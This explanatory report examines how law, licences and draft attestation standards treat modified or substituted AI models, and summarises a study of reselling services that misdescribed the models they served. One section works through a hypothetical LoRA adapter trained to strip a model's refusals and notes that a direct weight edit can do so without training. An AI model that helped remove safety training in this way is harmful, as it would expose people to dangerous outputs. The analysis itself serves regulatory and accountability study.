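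Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether a modified model counts as a new model depends on who modified it. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model. If Meta fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B again, it would have to update the documentation but would not have created a new model. A student model that Meta trained from random weights would be harder to classify, because it might have its own large pre-training run.

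A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative sign of such a change is that

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the test is effectively whether the modifier used more than a third as much training data as the original developer. Few derivatives come close to that threshold. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens and the coding version on another 5.5 trillion, or 31% as many. If another company had done that extra training,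 it would have fallen just below the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. General-purpose models normally take more than 10²³ operations to train, so this fallback threshold is usually lower than one based on the actual compute.

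### A LoRA that removes refusals

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose a hosting company trains a LoRA adapter to answer dangerous requests, using 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and going through them five times. The adapter sees 5 million tokens, so the same formula gives

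6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is one millionth of the threshold. The true figure is somewhat lower because LoRA skips some of the calculations for the frozen weights. Even the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² is about 140,000 times the adapter's compute.

An adapter of this size may still be enough to undo a model's safety training. Zhou and colleagues list removing safety training through providers' own fine-tuning services among the known attacks, and the direct edit that removes refusals needs no training. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and compute is an even worse guide to whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

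The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, so the European Commission could in principle decide that a small edit had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. Its *General FAQ* suggests this would be unusual, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances and places most fine-tuning outside the rules.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. The guidelines don't settle what name a hosting company may use for the model in either case. They apply only to the AI Act, and liability falls under other laws.

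The EU amended the act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and a new ban on apps that create non-consensual intimate images, but no change to the one-third threshold. The summary gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, while the European Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025.

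Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Because the Commission treats a developer's updates to a model as the same model, a developer might argue that a recent version of an older model qualifies for the 2027 deadline.

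### Substantial modification in American law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified" or set a numerical threshold for it. A developer that used very little compute to remove a model's refusals could therefore have to publish a new report if a court or regulator interpreted the phrase in terms of risk.

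The law applies only to the developers of very large models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is someone who has used or intends to use that much compute. A hosting company that adds a small adapter to someone else's model would not qualify as a frontier developer, however much the adapter changed the model's behaviour.

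The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, so it would not have covered a student the same size as its teacher. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so the current text may differ from the 2025 clause.

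### Misdescribed services

General consumer law is better suited to a customer who has received the wrong model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* defines a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect the customer's decisions. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, and it doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

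A hosting company that advertises Llama-3.1-8B but serves a copy with its refusals removed would have difficulty defending itself under this test. If it served an undisclosed 8-bit copy instead, it could argue that the compression wasn't material, so the case against it would be weaker unless it had advertised 16-bit weights. Materiality works somewhat like a tolerance, although the law doesn't set a numerical margin.

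Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and digital services, a service must match its description in the contract. The trader may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service in conformity with the contract only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The trader must also inform the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra. If a change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract, unless the trader lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost.

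For a service that a consumer uses continuously, the directive also puts the burden of proof on the trader if a fault appears while the contract is running. This could matter a lot for language models, since the trader has the weights and logs while the consumer sees only answers. But the directive protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession, so a software company that buys access to a model for its products has to rely mainly on its contract.

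### Names that licences require

Licences for open models regulate names more directly. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who uses the model or its outputs to create, train or fine-tune another model, and then makes that model available, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The rule covers distillation as well as fine-tuning, so a student model trained on Llama's outputs must use the name even if it contains none of Llama's weights.

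Not all developers follow this rule. Nvidia put the required word, "Llama", at the start of the name Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a model that comes under a similar licence. DeepSeek put it near the end of the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The naming rule protects Meta's claim to credit more than it protects customers. A hosting company could fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, keep the original name and still comply, because the name starts with "Llama". Customers could tell from the name where the model came from, but not that it had been changed.

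Other licences require a notice of changes instead. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen and Mistral models, requires anyone who distributes modified files to mark them as modified. But a company that runs a model on its own servers isn't distributing the files, so its customers may never see a notice. Google's terms for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 count a hosted service as distribution and a model distilled from Gemma's outputs as a derivative. However, the notice must appear on the modified files, which customers of a hosted service don't normally receive.

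A licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever uses the model. If a hosting company breaks it, the developer can object, but the company's customers usually can't enforce it.

### Dated snapshots and moving names

Developers that sell access to their own models usually offer two kinds of name. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one fixed version, or *snapshot*, while a general name can move to a newer version. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised that a dated Claude snapshot would not change and would be identical on every cloud platform. Its undated aliases moved to the newest snapshot, usually within about a week of release. Anthropic also promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

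In its documentation that year, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before it switched a Gemini name ending in "latest" to another version. That is enough time to rerun a set of tests but may be too little to adapt a large product. A customer who needs stable behaviour is better off with a dated snapshot, at least until the developer retires it.

What counts as substitution also changes when a provider reassigns a model name to a new version. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for DeepSeek-V3-0324 in the spring of 2025 and reassigned it to DeepSeek-V3.1 in August. A reseller that kept serving the older version under that name would have been serving the right model only until August. To test such a reseller, an auditor needs reference answers collected from DeepSeek at about the same time as the reseller's answers.

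### Draft standards for attesting a model

Technical standards could give all these rules a common way to identify a model. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. One of them, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (2025), defines a general format for signed reports about devices and software. Several engineers have proposed ways to attest AI models, but the proposals below are individual drafts that the IETF has not adopted.

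*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines model integrity as meaning that the weights and architecture have not been altered from a known good state. This is close to the weights definition of substitution. The attestation report it proposes would contain one hash of the weights and architecture together and another of only the computational graph, which describes the operations the model performs.

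Full fine-tuning or merging a LoRA would change the weight hash but normally not the architecture hash. Together, the hashes would therefore show that a model had the expected architecture but different weights, though not where those weights came from. Messous and colleagues leave training lineage to separate documents. One of their example identifiers, "llama3-8b", gives only a family and a size, so the weight hash would have to distinguish the original from its derivatives.

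Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records linking the training data to the weights, the weights to a particular deployment, and the deployment to each answer. Every answer would carry a signature and the hash of the weights that supposedly produced it. Sharif's list of threats includes a provider that silently switches to a less capable model to save money, and one that passes off a distilled copy as the original.

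Sharif treats quantised and fine-tuned copies differently. A quantised copy gets its own record, which links it to the full-precision model and lists the rounding error in each layer, so a customer could accept an 8-bit copy of the right model and reject an unrelated model. There is no equivalent record for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model would need a new record for its weights, and the proposed format has no field for the model it came from.

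Like any attestation, both drafts depend on trustworthy software. The February version of the first was due to expire on 27 August 2026 and Sharif's on 2 October 2026, unless new versions replaced them.

### Misdescribed models in the market

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which the developers of IRIS cite, provides the best evidence of how often sellers misdescribe closed models. It examines *shadow APIs*, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. Many customers live in places where the models' developers don't sell access. The researchers found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

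A study tested eight models on each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025, for 24 endpoints. Its main method, LLMmap, sends a set of chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version.

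| Advertised model | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |

These matches are good evidence that something was wrong, but weaker evidence of what the services were running. The two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which a model of that size and generation could hardly have managed. More likely, the services were running a model missing from LLMmap's database, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

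Saving money can't explain every case either. Two endpoints matched a larger, more expensive model from the same developer, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched its successor. The reseller behind one of those two charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could profit without using a cheaper model.

The researchers checked LLMmap on six endpoints they controlled, three honest and three with a substitute. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, fewer than one of the 24 commercial endpoints would fail by chance on average. The rate could differ for real resellers, which may add system prompts or change settings in ways the controlled endpoints did not.

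The researchers also used Gao and colleagues' matching test, which detected a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between a shadow endpoint and the official service. The test missed 18.7% of substitutions on the controlled endpoints.

Neither method could reliably recognise a derivative of the same size. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that testing answers alone can't establish whether a substitute is distilled, fine-tuned, quantised or another version. The closest case in the table is DeepSeek-Chat on service A, which matched an earlier DeepSeek release of similar architecture. That suggests LLMmap can sometimes separate related releases, but nobody outside the service knows what it was running.

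The two DeepSeek-Reasoner failures may not involve different weights. At the time, DeepSeek's own service used the same model for DeepSeek-Reasoner, with written reasoning switched on, and DeepSeek-Chat, with it switched off. A reseller that switched reasoning off would have sold customers a worse service, but it would not have substituted the model under the weights definition.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three services passed the fingerprint check, but each answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. The researchers suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning reduced or disabled. A customer could complain that the service was badly misdescribed without proving that anyone had replaced the model.

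The study covers only three services, which the researchers chose for their popularity and range of models, so 45.8% is not an estimate for the whole market. Customers who suspect a substitution may have no one to hold responsible. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.
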